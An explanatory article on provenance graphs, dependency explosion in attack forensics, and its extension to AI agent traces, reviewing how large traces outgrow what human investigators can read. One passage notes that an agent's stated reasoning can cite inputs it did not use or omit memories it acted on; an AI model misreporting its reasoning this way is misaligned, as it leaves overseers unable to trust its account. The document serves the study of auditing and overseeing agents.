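# Dependency explosion and the human readability of large provenance graphs

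## What a provenance graph records

A provenance graph records where a result came from as a network of nodes and arrows. The nodes represent data items, the processes that read or produced them, and the responsible agents (people, organizations or programs). The arrows link each item to whatever it came from. Scientists keep such graphs so that others can check or repeat a computation. Security analysts build them from a computer's logs after a break-in to learn how the intruder got in and what they touched. Developers have recently begun building them for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps by calling tools, reading files and sending messages.

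A provenance graph is built from a trace, which records the events of a run in order. An AI agent's trace, also called a transcript, holds its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A trace shows little more than the order of events. The graph adds the connections between them, so a reader can start from one result and follow the arrows back to everything it may depend on. This works well for short runs, but in long ones the path back tends to include almost everything that happened earlier. Researchers in attack forensics call this problem dependency explosion.

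### The W3C vocabulary

Much of the field takes its terms from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

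The relations have past-tense names because they describe what has already happened. `used(a, e)` means that activity a began using entity e. `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` means that activity a finished producing entity e. `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` is the stronger claim that e2 is a transformation of e1, an update of it, or a new entity built from it.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", changing one of them produces a new entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge are two entities, and the drive used the first and generated the second. A document that goes through five versions likewise becomes five nodes.

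An activity can use something that its output does not derive from. Suppose an artist mixes two paints and puts only one of them on the canvas. The activity of painting used both, but the picture derives from one. W3C therefore treats a chain of use and generation as necessary but not sufficient for derivation, and does not specify how to establish that real influence took place. Most of the difficulty with large graphs starts with this gap, because software can log use and generation with little overhead, while derivation requires knowledge of what happened inside the activity. An edge or path that corresponds to no real influence is a false dependency.

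### Processes, files and sockets

In computer security the activities are running processes, and the entities are mostly files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). The edges come from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or sends data. Linux and Windows both ship with tools that log these calls. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the area, includes an eight-node graph of a web server answering one request. A shell starts the server, and a worker process reads the request from a network address, reads a page and a shared library from disk, and writes the reply to the network.

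*SPARSE* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) represents each event as an edge e = (u, v, t), where u is the source, v the destination and t the time. Each edge points in the direction that data or control flows. A read runs from file to process, and a write from process to file. Data received from the network runs from socket to process, and starting a program creates an edge from the old process to the new one. A file usually stays a single node however often its contents change, so the graph tracks those changes through edge timestamps, whereas the W3C model uses separate versions of the file.

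Logs at this level don't record what happens inside a process. If a process reads nine files and then writes a tenth, the log doesn't show which of the nine affected the tenth. Inam and colleagues explain that an analyst therefore has to assume each output depends on every earlier input.

### Backward and forward traces

An investigator starts from something like a suspicious file or a surprising payment. When arrows are drawn in the direction of flow, the backward trace is everything in the graph that can reach that starting point. The W3C relations describe the same links but point from result to source. The forward trace is everything reachable from a chosen item, and so everything that item may have affected.

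A path counts only if its timestamps increase. In the notation of Ying and colleagues, an edge (u₁, v₁, t₁) leads to an edge (u₂, v₂, t₂) only if v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂. This is because rewriting a file at one o'clock, for example, cannot affect what a process read from it at noon.

*Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues, 2005) applies the rule by giving each object in the growing graph a time threshold. A backward trace adds an event if it affected the object before the threshold, and a forward trace adds an event if the object affected it after the threshold. In the paper's example of a forward trace, an attacker replaces the standard Unix program for listing files with one that also sends private files to a collection site. Tracing forward from the replacement shows whose files leaked.

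The same method works across several machines if one administrator controls them all. King and colleagues use addresses and sequence numbers to match each packet sent with the packet received, then join the sending and receiving processes with an edge. They base the whole method on Leslie Lamport's happens-before relation, under which one event precedes another if a chain of local steps and messages leads from the first to the second. Such a chain shows that the first event could have influenced the second, but not that it did.

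### From an agent's trace to a graph

An AI agent's log often stores a tool call, its arguments and its result in a single record. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits that record in two. The call becomes an activity because it is an event with an actor and a time interval. The output becomes an entity because it has content that a reader can compare with other content. The same distinction applies to the rest of a trace.

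| In the trace | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Message or instruction | An entity | The sender's step generated it; the receiver's step used it |
| Tool call and result | An activity for the call, an entity for the output | The call used its arguments and generated the output |
| File read or edit | An activity, and an entity for each version of the file | A read used one version; an edit generated the next |
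| Memory entry | An activity for the write, an entity for the entry | The write generated the entry; a later read used it |
| Launch of a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) | An activity for the sub-agent's run, and an agent node | The launching step started the run; the sub-agent acted on behalf of its parent |

The relation in the last row, W3C's `actedOnBehalfOf`, matters for accountability because it leaves some responsibility with whoever delegated the work. A chain of these edges can lead from a sub-agent up to the human principal who answers for what the agents do.

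Edges are harder to obtain than nodes, but one way to get them is to record them while the agent runs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) wraps the language model in code that saves every prompt, response and model setting, and adds a one-line marker to each tool so that its inputs and outputs go into the same graph. The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model is to choose the settings for each layer and each choice affects the next. A query can trace a bad decision at layer two back to the exact prompt and response, and forward to the later layers it affected. The evaluation consists of example queries on a workflow that mimics the printer's, so it shows that the links can be followed but doesn't test whether they are accurate.

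When nobody recorded the edges, software has to reconstruct them from the log. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) adds an edge when the arguments of a later call contain an identifier, file path or web address from an earlier output. It adds looser matches, such as a shared search term, as candidate edges. A language model may then propose changes to the draft graph, and the system keeps exact edges, candidates and the model's edits distinguishable. Exact matching will miss the dependency when an agent reads a figure in one document and acts on it without repeating it.

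The fact that one step came before another does not show that the second depended on the first. Wang and colleagues record order only in timestamps, not as a relation. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) describes a graph that stores "precedes" edges for fidelity to the log but excludes them from path traversal. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) uses the term "full history" for the opposite approach, which assumes that each step used every earlier step, and ranks it as the weakest basis for an edge. Edges that the trace itself contains and edges that come from extra logging are stronger, though even an observed edge proves only that two steps touched the same resource.

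Zhao tested how much recovered edges add by predicting which agent runs would fail in six collections, first with the recovered edges and then with rewired ones. The rewiring kept the number of earlier steps each step depended on but changed which steps they were. The predictions were almost equally good. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average difference was 0.0003, in favor of the rewired edges. The test is narrow because it reduced each graph to four summary numbers, two of which the rewiring could not change. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a plausible-looking graph as evidence that its particular edges are right.

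An agent's stated reasoning does not solve the problem. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions, so Wang and colleagues class any edge drawn from such text as a self-report. To establish that a step depended on an input, someone has to change or remove the input and rerun the step.

### A purchase by four agents

In an invented example, a firm run by AI agents needs a new pump. One agent requests it, a second finds a supplier, a third approves the order and a fourth pays. Each agent's run is an activity, and all four agents act on behalf of the firm's owner, the human principal. The four activities and seven data items make eleven nodes, and there are eleven events. The node count leaves out the agents and the owner, who carry responsibility but no data.

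| Time | Source → destination | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Stock report → requesting run | used |
| 09:05 | Requesting run → purchase request | wasGeneratedBy |
| 09:10 | Electricity invoice → payment run | used |
| 09:20 | Purchase request → sourcing run | used |
| 09:40 | Supplier's quote → sourcing run | used |
| 09:50 | Sourcing run → order | wasGeneratedBy |
| 10:00 | Order → approval run | used |
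| 10:15 | Approval run → approval | wasGeneratedBy |
| 10:20 | Approval → sourcing run | used |
| 10:30 | Approval → payment run | used |
| 10:35 | Payment run → payment | wasGeneratedBy |

A trace back from the payment at 10:35 includes everything the payment run read before then, because any of it may have affected the payment. The run read the electricity invoice at 09:10 and the approval at 10:30. The approval run produced the approval at 10:15, after reading the order at 10:00. The sourcing run produced the order at 09:50, after reading the purchase request and the supplier's quote, so the trace includes those too.

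The sourcing run also received a copy of the approval at 10:20, but it had issued the order half an hour earlier, so the trace excludes this event. Without the time rule, the trace would be circular, with the order depending on its own approval. The purchase request leads back to the requesting run and the stock report. The trace ends there because no event in the log produced the report.

The trace has returned ten of the eleven events. One of them, the electricity invoice, is a false dependency because it had nothing to do with the pump. The trace includes it because the payment agent handled both bills in one run and the log does not separate them. A `wasDerivedFrom` edge from the payment to the approval would resolve the ambiguity, but nobody recorded one.

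A forward trace from the supplier's quote includes the order, the approval and the payment. It also includes the 10:20 copy of the approval, because the quote influenced what the sourcing run received then. The backward trace left that copy out. If the quote turns out to be fraudulent, the items in the forward trace are the places to look for damage.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how good a trace is. Precision is the share of returned events that matter. Recall is the share of events that matter that the trace returned. If R is the set of returned events and M the set that matters,

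precision = |R ∩ M| / |R|  and  recall = |R ∩ M| / |M|.

Nine events are relevant to why the firm paid for the pump. The trace returned all nine plus the electricity invoice, so its precision was 90% and its recall was 100%.

Trimming the trace can raise precision but lower recall. If an investigator keeps only events from 10:00 onward, the four that remain all matter, so precision rises to 100%. But recall falls to 4/9, or 44%, and the trace no longer includes the supplier's quote. An incomplete log also lowers recall. If the quote had arrived through an unlogged channel, the trace would have missed one of the nine events, and the graph would not have shown the gap.

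Both figures depend on the question. Someone who only wants to know whether the approval agent read the order before approving it needs two of the ten events in the trace, those at 10:00 and 10:15, so the trace's precision for that question is 20%.

They also depend on somebody knowing which events matter. Researchers who stage a simulated attack know which events belong to it. In one such data theft that Ying and colleagues examined, about 22 of some 200,000 returned edges belonged to the attack, a precision of roughly 0.01%. This information is scarce for AI agents. As a first step, Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct dependency edges by hand in ten traces, and they describe the lack of benchmarks for the quality of these graphs as an open problem.

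## Why a backward trace returns almost everything

The trace from the pump payment contained one false dependency, the electricity invoice, because one payment run had handled both bills. On a real computer, a program may run for weeks and handle thousands of unrelated items. Each false dependency then brings its own history into the trace, and the events in those histories soon outnumber the ones an investigator wants to see.

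### From BackTracker to "dependence explosion"

In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan presented BackTracker, an early tool for tracing break-ins automatically. An administrator gives it a sign of intrusion, such as an altered program file, and it builds the backward trace from there. King and Chen tried it on a computer they had left open to attack. One day's log held 1,204,166 events. The trace from an altered login program contained 9,825 of them, less than 1% of the log but still far too many to read easily. After they set the tool to ignore certain files and helper programs, 28 events remained, enough to follow the attack from the web server to the altered program.

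*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) calls this problem "dependence explosion" and cites papers from 2005 and 2010 for it. Lee, Zhang and Xu attribute it mainly to long-running processes that handle many separate inputs. Their remedy, execution partitioning, splits such a process into short units of work so that each output connects only to the inputs of its own unit.

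In their main example, a user with the Firefox browser and an email program open visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious page. The user clicked it, and Firefox downloaded a program that opened a back door into the computer. An administrator who later notices this program running can trace it to a file, and the file to Firefox. The trace then branches, because any of Firefox's 225 network connections could have supplied the file, although only one did. It branches again at the email program, which had handled all 14 emails, although only one had led to the file.

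The trace includes the rest because the analyst has to assume, as before, that each output depends on every earlier input. This rule is crude, but it keeps every real dependency that passed through the process, provided the log recorded the input. Guessing which input mattered is riskier because, for example, an administrator might pick whichever connection was active just before Firefox wrote the file, and here that connection went to Google. Firefox writes files in a separate thread, possibly after a delay, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

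### The arithmetic

Suppose a process reads one item, writes one item, and does this 100 times. Each output really depends only on the item that the process read just before. Under the conservative rule the first output depends on one input, the second on two, and the last on all 100. The total is

1 + 2 + … + 100 = (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050 dependencies.

Only 100 of the 5,050 dependencies are real, so precision is about 2%, while recall is 100%. For n rounds the rule gives n(n + 1)/2 dependencies, of which n are real, so precision is 2/(n + 1). If the process runs ten times as long, the number of dependencies rises about a hundredfold, to 500,500, and precision falls to about 0.2%, even though the work is no more complicated.

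Tracing back through several processes multiplies these numbers. Suppose a result came from a process that had read 100 items, each of those items came from a different process that had also read 100 items, and the same was true one stage further back. The trace can then reach

100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 items,

although the real chain contains only three, one at each stage.

This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all the items are different. In a real log, many branches lead back to the same files, and an item written early in the day has little history behind it. The log is also finite. Xu, Wu and colleagues found in *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (2016) that an average desktop computer produced more than a million events a day, so three stages with 100 inputs each could lead to about as many items as there are events in a day's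 log. In practice, the trace stops growing when it has taken in most of what it can reach.

Xu and colleagues warn that following a single false dependency for several steps can easily add hundreds of irrelevant results.

The pump purchase illustrates the effect with smaller numbers. Suppose the payment run had first handled 99 other purchases instead of the electricity bill. Each had the same paperwork as the pump, produced by separate requesting, sourcing and approval runs, and would add eight events to the trace, from the stock report to the approval. The trace from the pump payment would then return 801 events, of which nine concern the pump, and precision would fall from 90% to about 1%.

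### Three causes of a large trace

The arithmetic above describes false dependencies that come from coarse recording, which shows only what goes into and out of a process.

Many companies record even less than this. In 2026 Liu, Inam and colleagues studied the records of a commercial product that watches computers for attacks, in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*. To save space, the product records when a program opens a file but not when it reads, writes or closes it. An investigator then has to assume that data could flow between the program and the file at any time until the program ends. Suppose one program writes to file A and afterwards reads file B, and a second program then reads file A. A full log shows that the first program read B too late for B to affect what the second program read. With only the product's log, an investigator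 can't rule that out, so B becomes a false dependency.

Windows makes the problem worse because it leaves many of the operating system's jobs to service programs. Two unrelated programs that use the same service appear connected through it. On Linux, the kernel does much of this work itself, so no such node appears in the graph. Liu and colleagues found one Windows service process linked to more than 1,900 other processes. The most connected process on their Linux machine was linked to 507.

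Other dependencies are real but rarely help to explain a break-in. When programs start, they load shared libraries, which are files of common code, and read configuration files. *ZEBRA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives library loading as an example of the irrelevant edges that fill a trace. King and Chen had trouble with the file in which Linux lists logged-in users. The login program both reads and writes this file, so every new session depends on all the earlier ones.

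Windows keeps many settings in a database called the registry, and each time a program looks one up, the log gains an event. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Windows process with the most links to data had more than 290,000, while every process on the Linux machine had fewer than 8,000. Most of these links do not carry information from one process to another, so they lead to fewer false paths than the service programs do, but they still clutter the graph. In a master's thesis, *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance*, Saito (2025) looked for harmless routines that recur often enough to form a pattern. These routines made up between about 7% and 39% of the activity in public test data.

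Whether a dependency counts as false or merely uninformative can depend on how much detail the software recorded. A Linux command shell, where a user types commands, reads a history file when it starts and often writes to it when it exits, so King and Chen regarded each shell's dependence on earlier shells as real. Lee and colleagues divided the shell's run into units and found that nothing flowed from the unit that read the history file to the units that started other programs. At that level of detail, most of the dependencies through the file were false.

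In one staged attack, an intruder edited the history file to hide the break-in. A forward trace based on whole processes followed the file into every later shell and then into everything those shells started, reaching 348 processes and 512 files. The trace based on units contained four processes and one file. An investigator could also have shrunk the larger trace by ignoring the history file, but would then have missed the intruder's edit.

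Finally, a trace may be large because the result really depends on many things that matter. A company's annual accounts may draw on thousands of invoices, and an error in any of them could explain a wrong total. More detailed recording would make this trace larger, because each line of an invoice could become a separate node. The forensics papers contain little evidence about such cases, since they cover attacks in which a few events matter and the rest are background.

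Finer recording removes only false dependencies. If a program uses a library or an invoice affects the accounts, that dependency is real and remains however finely the software records it. Finer recording also adds overhead. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), puts the overhead of fine-grained methods at between 2 and 10 times.

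Liu and colleagues' results give some idea of how the causes compare. On a server that managed logins, leaving out 80 service programs reduced the graph from 3,173 nodes to 531. On one workstation, the same step reduced the graph only from 6,597 nodes to 6,246. Leaving out data items that fewer than two processes had touched reduced the workstation's graph to 1,015 nodes, so most of its nodes were data items that carried nothing from one process to another. The two causes overlap on the server, where leaving out such data items alone would have reduced the graph to 574 nodes.

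### How large the logs and graphs are

Xu and colleagues counted more than 200 million events a day from a group of 100 computers, which filled over 200 gigabytes of database. A server produced 10 to 100 times as many events as a desktop. Because intruders can stay hidden for months, Xu and colleagues think a company needs to keep six months to a year of data. For a bank with 200,000 computers, they estimate that this would take up 17 to 70 petabytes, or 17 to 70 million gigabytes.

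A trace returns only part of this data, but that part can still be enormous. Fang, Gao and colleagues say in *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation* that dependency graphs typically have more than 100,000 edges, and the graphs in their own tests averaged about a million. In one attack, a script downloaded a malicious file, which was then moved and renamed to hide it. The trace back from the renaming had 194,208 nodes and 3,273,769 edges. Twelve of those edges, about one in 270,000, showed how the attack had happened.

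| Study | Graph | Edges | Edges judged relevant or left after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTracker (2003) | Trace from an altered login program | 9,825 | 28 |
| Lee and colleagues | Trace from a program that opened a back door | 354 | 23 |
| Yang and colleagues | Complete graphs of two computers | 154,353 | 20 |
| Fang and colleagues | Trace from a renamed file | 3,273,769 | 12 |
| Liu and colleagues | Overlap of forward and backward traces, five Windows computers | 6,360 to 47,793 each | 249 to 1,154 each |
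| Liu and colleagues | The same overlap, one Linux computer | 53 | No reduction applied |

The rows are only roughly comparable. BackTracker's count includes only the first event from one item to another and leaves out repeats, while Yang and colleagues' figure covers everything recorded on two machines rather than a single trace. Liu and colleagues kept only events that were both downstream of the attack's origin and upstream of its effects, so a plain backward trace would have been at least as large. The striking contrast they report between Windows and Linux is based on only one Linux machine, and the intruder did different things on different computers.

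Most of these graphs also come from attacks that researchers staged or chose to study, so they may not be typical of graphs for ordinary files. Lee and colleagues instead recorded a laptop for 24 hours, picked 100 files at random and traced back from each one, first with whole processes and then with units. For 74 files, the first graph was more than ten times the size of the second, which they counted as an explosion. The graphs averaged 786 edges with whole processes and 67 with units.

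Even coarse recording sometimes gives a short trace. When Lee and colleagues traced the back door in the history-file attack to its source, the ordinary log produced a concise and correct graph because none of the processes on the path had run for long. The forward trace from the same attack did suffer from dependency explosion. The problem is common but not inevitable, and its severity depends on whether the path passes through a busy, long-running process.

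### An agent's context as a long-running process

In an AI agent, the equivalent of such a process is the context, the text that the language model works from at each step. The harness, the program that runs the agent, assembles this text from instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own earlier output. The model computes each output from the whole context, so anything in it could influence any later output. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and every result stays in the context, there are 5,050 possible dependencies between results and later steps, the same number as for the process that read and wrote 100 items, even if few of them are real.

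Wang and colleagues distinguish two relations that an ordinary log tends to conflate. USE means that the harness supplied an item to a step. DEPEND-ON means that the step would have gone differently without that item. A reasoning step may use ten retrieved passages but depend on only one. The harness can record USE automatically, but it cannot observe DEPEND-ON directly. A graph with only USE edges therefore applies the conservative rule to agents, including every item in the context that could have mattered, along with many that did not.

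An agent is easier to inspect than a browser because its context consists of readable text. An investigator who has the full trace can see exactly what was available at each step. But its activity may be harder to divide into units of work. Firefox opens unrelated pages, whereas an agent on a long task usually builds each step on earlier ones. A plan from the first hour may still guide a decision in the tenth. More of the trace may then consist of real, relevant dependencies, which finer recording would not remove.

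The evidence for agents is much weaker than the evidence for operating systems. The logs and graphs described above are measurements, but the claim that an agent's context produces the same kind of explosion is inferred from how harnesses and language models work. Wang and colleagues define the relations an investigator would need, but they found no benchmark in their catalog that tests a complete provenance chain. The edges that Wu and colleagues marked by hand also do not show how much a backward trace would return. The effects of context compaction, shared memory and messages between agents, described below, are also inferred.

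Context compaction replaces the earlier part of an agent's context with a summary when the agent runs short of space. The summary may depend on everything it replaced, and every later step may depend on the summary. Suppose an agent reads 100 new documents and then compacts its context, and does this three times. Its context now contains one summary, but a trace from its next output leads back through the summaries to 300 documents.

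Compaction shortens what the model reads, but the trace still includes all 300 documents. Some of them left no mark on the final summary, and these are false dependencies unless they influenced the agent by another route, such as a file it wrote earlier. Compaction also makes real dependencies harder to confirm and the trace harder to narrow. An investigator can search the earlier context for the exact figure an agent relied on, but the summary may contain only a rounded number or a conclusion drawn from that figure.

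Shared memory lets dependencies pass from one run to another. An agent may save a note that other agents read weeks later, and the note may depend on anything in the first agent's context at the time. A ten-minute run can therefore depend on several months of history. The Linux login file had a similar effect, connecting each new session to all the earlier ones.

If the harness records the whole memory as one node, every reading of it depends on every earlier note. If each note has its own node, a step depends only on the notes that the harness gave it. When an agent changes a note, Wang and colleagues add an UPDATE edge from the new version to the old one. Some memory systems do not track versions, however, so software has to infer which note replaced which.

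Messages between agents multiply the history behind each output, as in the three-stage example. A message may depend on the sender's whole context, and once it enters the receiver's context, it may influence everything the receiver does next. Suppose ten agents each read 100 different documents and then each send one short message to all the others. Each agent's next output may then depend on up to 1,000 documents, although the agent itself read only 100 of them and nine messages. If the approval agent in the pump example had also exchanged messages with sales and legal agents before approving the order, the trace from the payment would include whatever those agents had read.

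Starting a sub-agent with a fresh context can limit this growth, because the sub-agent's output depends only on its instructions and what it reads. But the parent agent wrote those instructions from its own context, so a trace that continues past them also includes the parent's history. The sub-agent's report goes back into the parent's context, where it may influence every later step.

The same uncertainty arises in deciding which agent was responsible for an outcome. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that a sub-agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. In a firm whose agents write to one another all day, a backward trace from a bad payment may include nearly all of them without showing which message changed the outcome.

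## How much of a trace a person can read

Someone has to read a backward trace from a bad payment, even if it includes nearly every agent in a firm. Whether they can depends on the trace's size and what they want to know. The pump purchase illustrates each of the main tasks.

| Task | Question about the pump | What the reader has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path | Did the supplier's quote affect the payment? | The events between two known points |
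| Finding a cause | Why did the firm pay this amount? | The history behind one result, until the cause turns up |
| Noticing something unexpected | Did any agent do something odd? | Everything, without knowing what to look for |
| Judging that nothing is missing | Did the approval agent see every document it needed? | Everything, plus some independent idea of what should be there |

Path-following is the easiest of these to test, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can score it.

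### Drawings of graphs

Graphs are usually drawn as node-link diagrams, with dots or boxes for the nodes and lines for the edges. The main alternative is a matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each node and a mark wherever two nodes are connected. Fekete (2014), in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, lists the trade-offs. A matrix has none of the crossing lines and overlapping nodes of a node-link diagram, so it stays legible for dense graphs, but it takes up more space and fewer people are used to it. Paths are also hard to follow in a matrix, because for each step the reader has to find a mark in one row, identify the node its column stands for, and then find that node's row.

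Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared node-link diagrams with matrices on seven tasks, such as finding the most connected node, a common neighbor of two nodes or a path between them. The random graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes and three levels of density. Above 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks, but node-link diagrams were consistently better for finding paths. That matters for provenance because tracing a result back means following paths.

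Later experiments had many more participants. *Understanding node-link and matrix visualizations of networks* (2019) describes an online test with 600 people and networks of 20 or 50 nodes. People answered faster and more accurately overall with node-link diagrams, but matrix users got steadily faster with practice, so part of the difference may be familiarity. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, tested 864 people on networks of 258 and 332 nodes, with tools for zooming and highlighting. On ten tasks, mostly about connections, people with node-link diagrams were more accurate on five and less accurate on three. Matrices were better for two of the four tasks about groups of nodes. Many matrix users gave up counting the links between two nodes in the smaller network. One participant wrote that finding a path "seems almost impossible when it's more than 2 or 3 connections".

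These comparisons don't show how large a graph can get before people fail even with the better drawing. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, looked for that limit in node-link diagrams. Twenty-two people with a background in computer science saw 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. For each graph, they had to count the nodes on the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, or answer that they were unsure.

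| Edges per node | Nodes at which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time | Edges in a graph of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

In the densest graphs with 75 nodes or more, about one answer in six was correct, which is what guessing would produce.

The participants also wore sensors for brain activity and heart rate, and a camera tracked their pupils. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose as the task got harder, then fell for the hardest graphs. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think people had stopped trying by then. Among the densest graphs, people did not spend longer on the larger ones, probably because they soon saw that the task was too hard and answered "unsure". A short reading time is therefore poor evidence that somebody understood a graph.

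The participants could not zoom, filter or highlight anything, so the limits apply to a still picture. An investigator can also use the direction and time of each edge to rule out paths, which should make the task easier, but the path that explains an attack need not be the shortest. Even with generous allowances, most traces from attack forensics are far too large. BackTracker's filtered trace of 28 events is well within the limits, but Liu and colleagues' Windows graphs are at or beyond them even after reduction. Fang and colleagues' trace from a renamed file had about 1,100 times as many nodes as the largest graph in the experiment.

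Researchers have seldom asked people to read graphs that big. In *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues reviewed 152 experiments and found that three quarters used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Of the 24 that used more than 500 nodes, 20 tested tools for exploring one part of the graph at a time. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025) covers 59 papers with user studies of virtual reality and other immersive displays, but only one of them examined how large a graph can get before people can no longer analyze it. In that study, the error rate in tracing paths rose linearly with the number of edges minus the number of nodes.

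### Displays built for provenance

A tool that groups nodes and lets the reader open one group at a time should work better than a still picture. Borkin, Yeh and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Evaluation of Filesystem Provenance Visualization Tools*, using records of which processes had read and written which files. They first interviewed seven specialists in such data, who could analyze small parts of a graph but usually had to read the raw data line by line to understand a whole system. A five-minute job that compiled a set of programs produced a graph of 46,100 nodes and 157,455 edges.

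Borkin's team then built InProv, which arranges groups of nodes around a ring, and compared it with Orbiter, a node-link tool that also groups nodes. The 27 participants were IT staff, scientists and provenance specialists. They each answered eight questions, with five minutes per question. Some questions asked for a particular process, such as the one that aligned a patient's medical images. Others asked what had happened, such as which program a user had started before complaining that their computer was "acting weird".

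| Size of graph | Correct with InProv | Correct with Orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 346 nodes | 81% | 83% |
| 1,192 to 5,480 nodes | 65% | 50% |

The method of grouping mattered too. One version grouped nodes that came from the same burst of activity, and the other grouped them by which process had started which. In both tools, people were more accurate and almost twice as fast with the time-based groups.

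So a good display helps, but people still got about a third of the questions wrong on the larger graphs. More time would probably not have helped much, because in a pilot test people who had no answer after five minutes generally never found the right one. Participants also knew from the questions what to look for, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would have noticed something unexpected. The largest graph in the test was only about an eighth the size of the one from the five-minute compiling job.

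A reader who opens groups one at a time sees only part of the graph and has to remember the rest or keep going back to it. Early users of InProv complained that after opening a group they no longer knew how they had got there or which part of the graph they were looking at, so the designers added a list of the groups the user had opened and small pictures of the earlier rings.

### What security teams read

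Security teams have the most practical experience with provenance graphs. For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten technical managers at organizations that make or use attack-detection software. All ten considered provenance-based tools more effective than conventional ones because the results are easier to interpret. A conventional tool raises separate alarms, while a provenance graph connects related alarms to each other and to their cause. Four of the managers' organizations had already adopted a provenance-based tool.

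The managers interviewed said that experienced analysts can easily understand the graphs even when they contain only low-level events. This was their opinion, though; they knew the technology well, and nobody tested their analysts. Most of the managers named operating cost, which includes the analysts' time, as the main obstacle to wider use. Dong and colleagues add that some research systems raise fewer false alarms but leave analysts with a large amount of provenance data to inspect, while others leave less to inspect but raise many false alarms.

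In *Lessons Learned through Customer Discovery in a Provenance-based Security Start-Up*, Goyal and Bates (2026) report on their interviews with hundreds of possible customers and suppliers of the company where they work, which develops provenance-based security tools. Most investigations were brief, and few teams traced an alert back to everything connected with it. Analysts work through a playbook, a fixed series of queries for confirming or dismissing an alert, and some have contractual deadlines for closing it. When alerts stay open longest, it is often because the analyst is waiting for a device's owner to reply.

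When Goyal and Bates showed analysts a provenance graph, many mistook it for a process tree, a simpler diagram that shows which program started which. A process tree omits the files and messages through which one program can affect another. Some teams already use an AI system to write an account of an attack, although analysts worry about invented details.

For most alerts, analysts seem to read very little of the trace. This finding comes from Goyal and Bates, who call their evidence anecdotal and have a product to sell. Their account is still probably a better guide than that of Dong and colleagues, because they asked people about their daily work, whereas Dong and colleagues asked managers to compare types of product.

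### The reading time of an agent's trace

People who evaluate AI agents can't always stop at a playbook, because they often want to know how the agent did its task as well as whether it succeeded. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a "human attention bottleneck" in this kind of evaluation. A transcript may run to hundreds or thousands of pages, and the reviewer has to know the subject and connect events that are far apart. Qualified reviewers don't gain more time as the number of transcripts grows. The paper presents a tool and doesn't test readers, but a rough reading time is easy to work out.

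Language models process text in units called tokens. Suppose that a token is 0.75 words on average and that a person reads 250 words a minute. Then

reading time in hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60) = tokens / 20,000.

The 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues use as their example takes 650 hours to read, or about 16 weeks at 40 hours a week. For the investigation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, described below, reading 1,300 transcripts at the same speed would take 65,000 hours if each had one million tokens. That is more than 32 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

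Both assumptions suit ordinary English prose. Code, tables and error messages take longer to understand, and a reviewer has to stop reading to check something. Repeated passages take less time because the reader can skip them. But even at five times the speed, a person would need 130 hours to read the single run and six and a half years to read the whole set.

### Skimming and sharing the work

In practice, a reviewer would skim the trace and stop at whatever looked important. Skimming can work when the cause of a problem stands out, such as an error message just before a crash, but it works badly when the explanation depends on several events. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of a run, the chance of seeing any particular event is 10%, but the chance of seeing both of two events is about 1%, and all of three about 0.1%.

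A skilled reviewer does better than chance by choosing what to read, but an event may look important only to someone who already knows about another one. Suppose that, early in a long run, the sourcing agent reads a message with new bank details for the pump supplier and saves them to shared memory. Eight hours later, the payment agent pays into that account. The message looks like routine correspondence, and the payment matches the details on file. A reviewer would suspect fraud only after connecting the message to the payment and realizing that nobody had checked the new details with the supplier. No event in the trace records the missing check, so a reader who skims would not notice it.

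Reading a few pages on either side of a suspicious event doesn't solve this because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a tool call may reuse something from many steps earlier, and neighboring calls may be unrelated. Following the graph's edges is a better way to find distant events, but if the payment agent had all its information in one context, the edges lead back to everything in that context.

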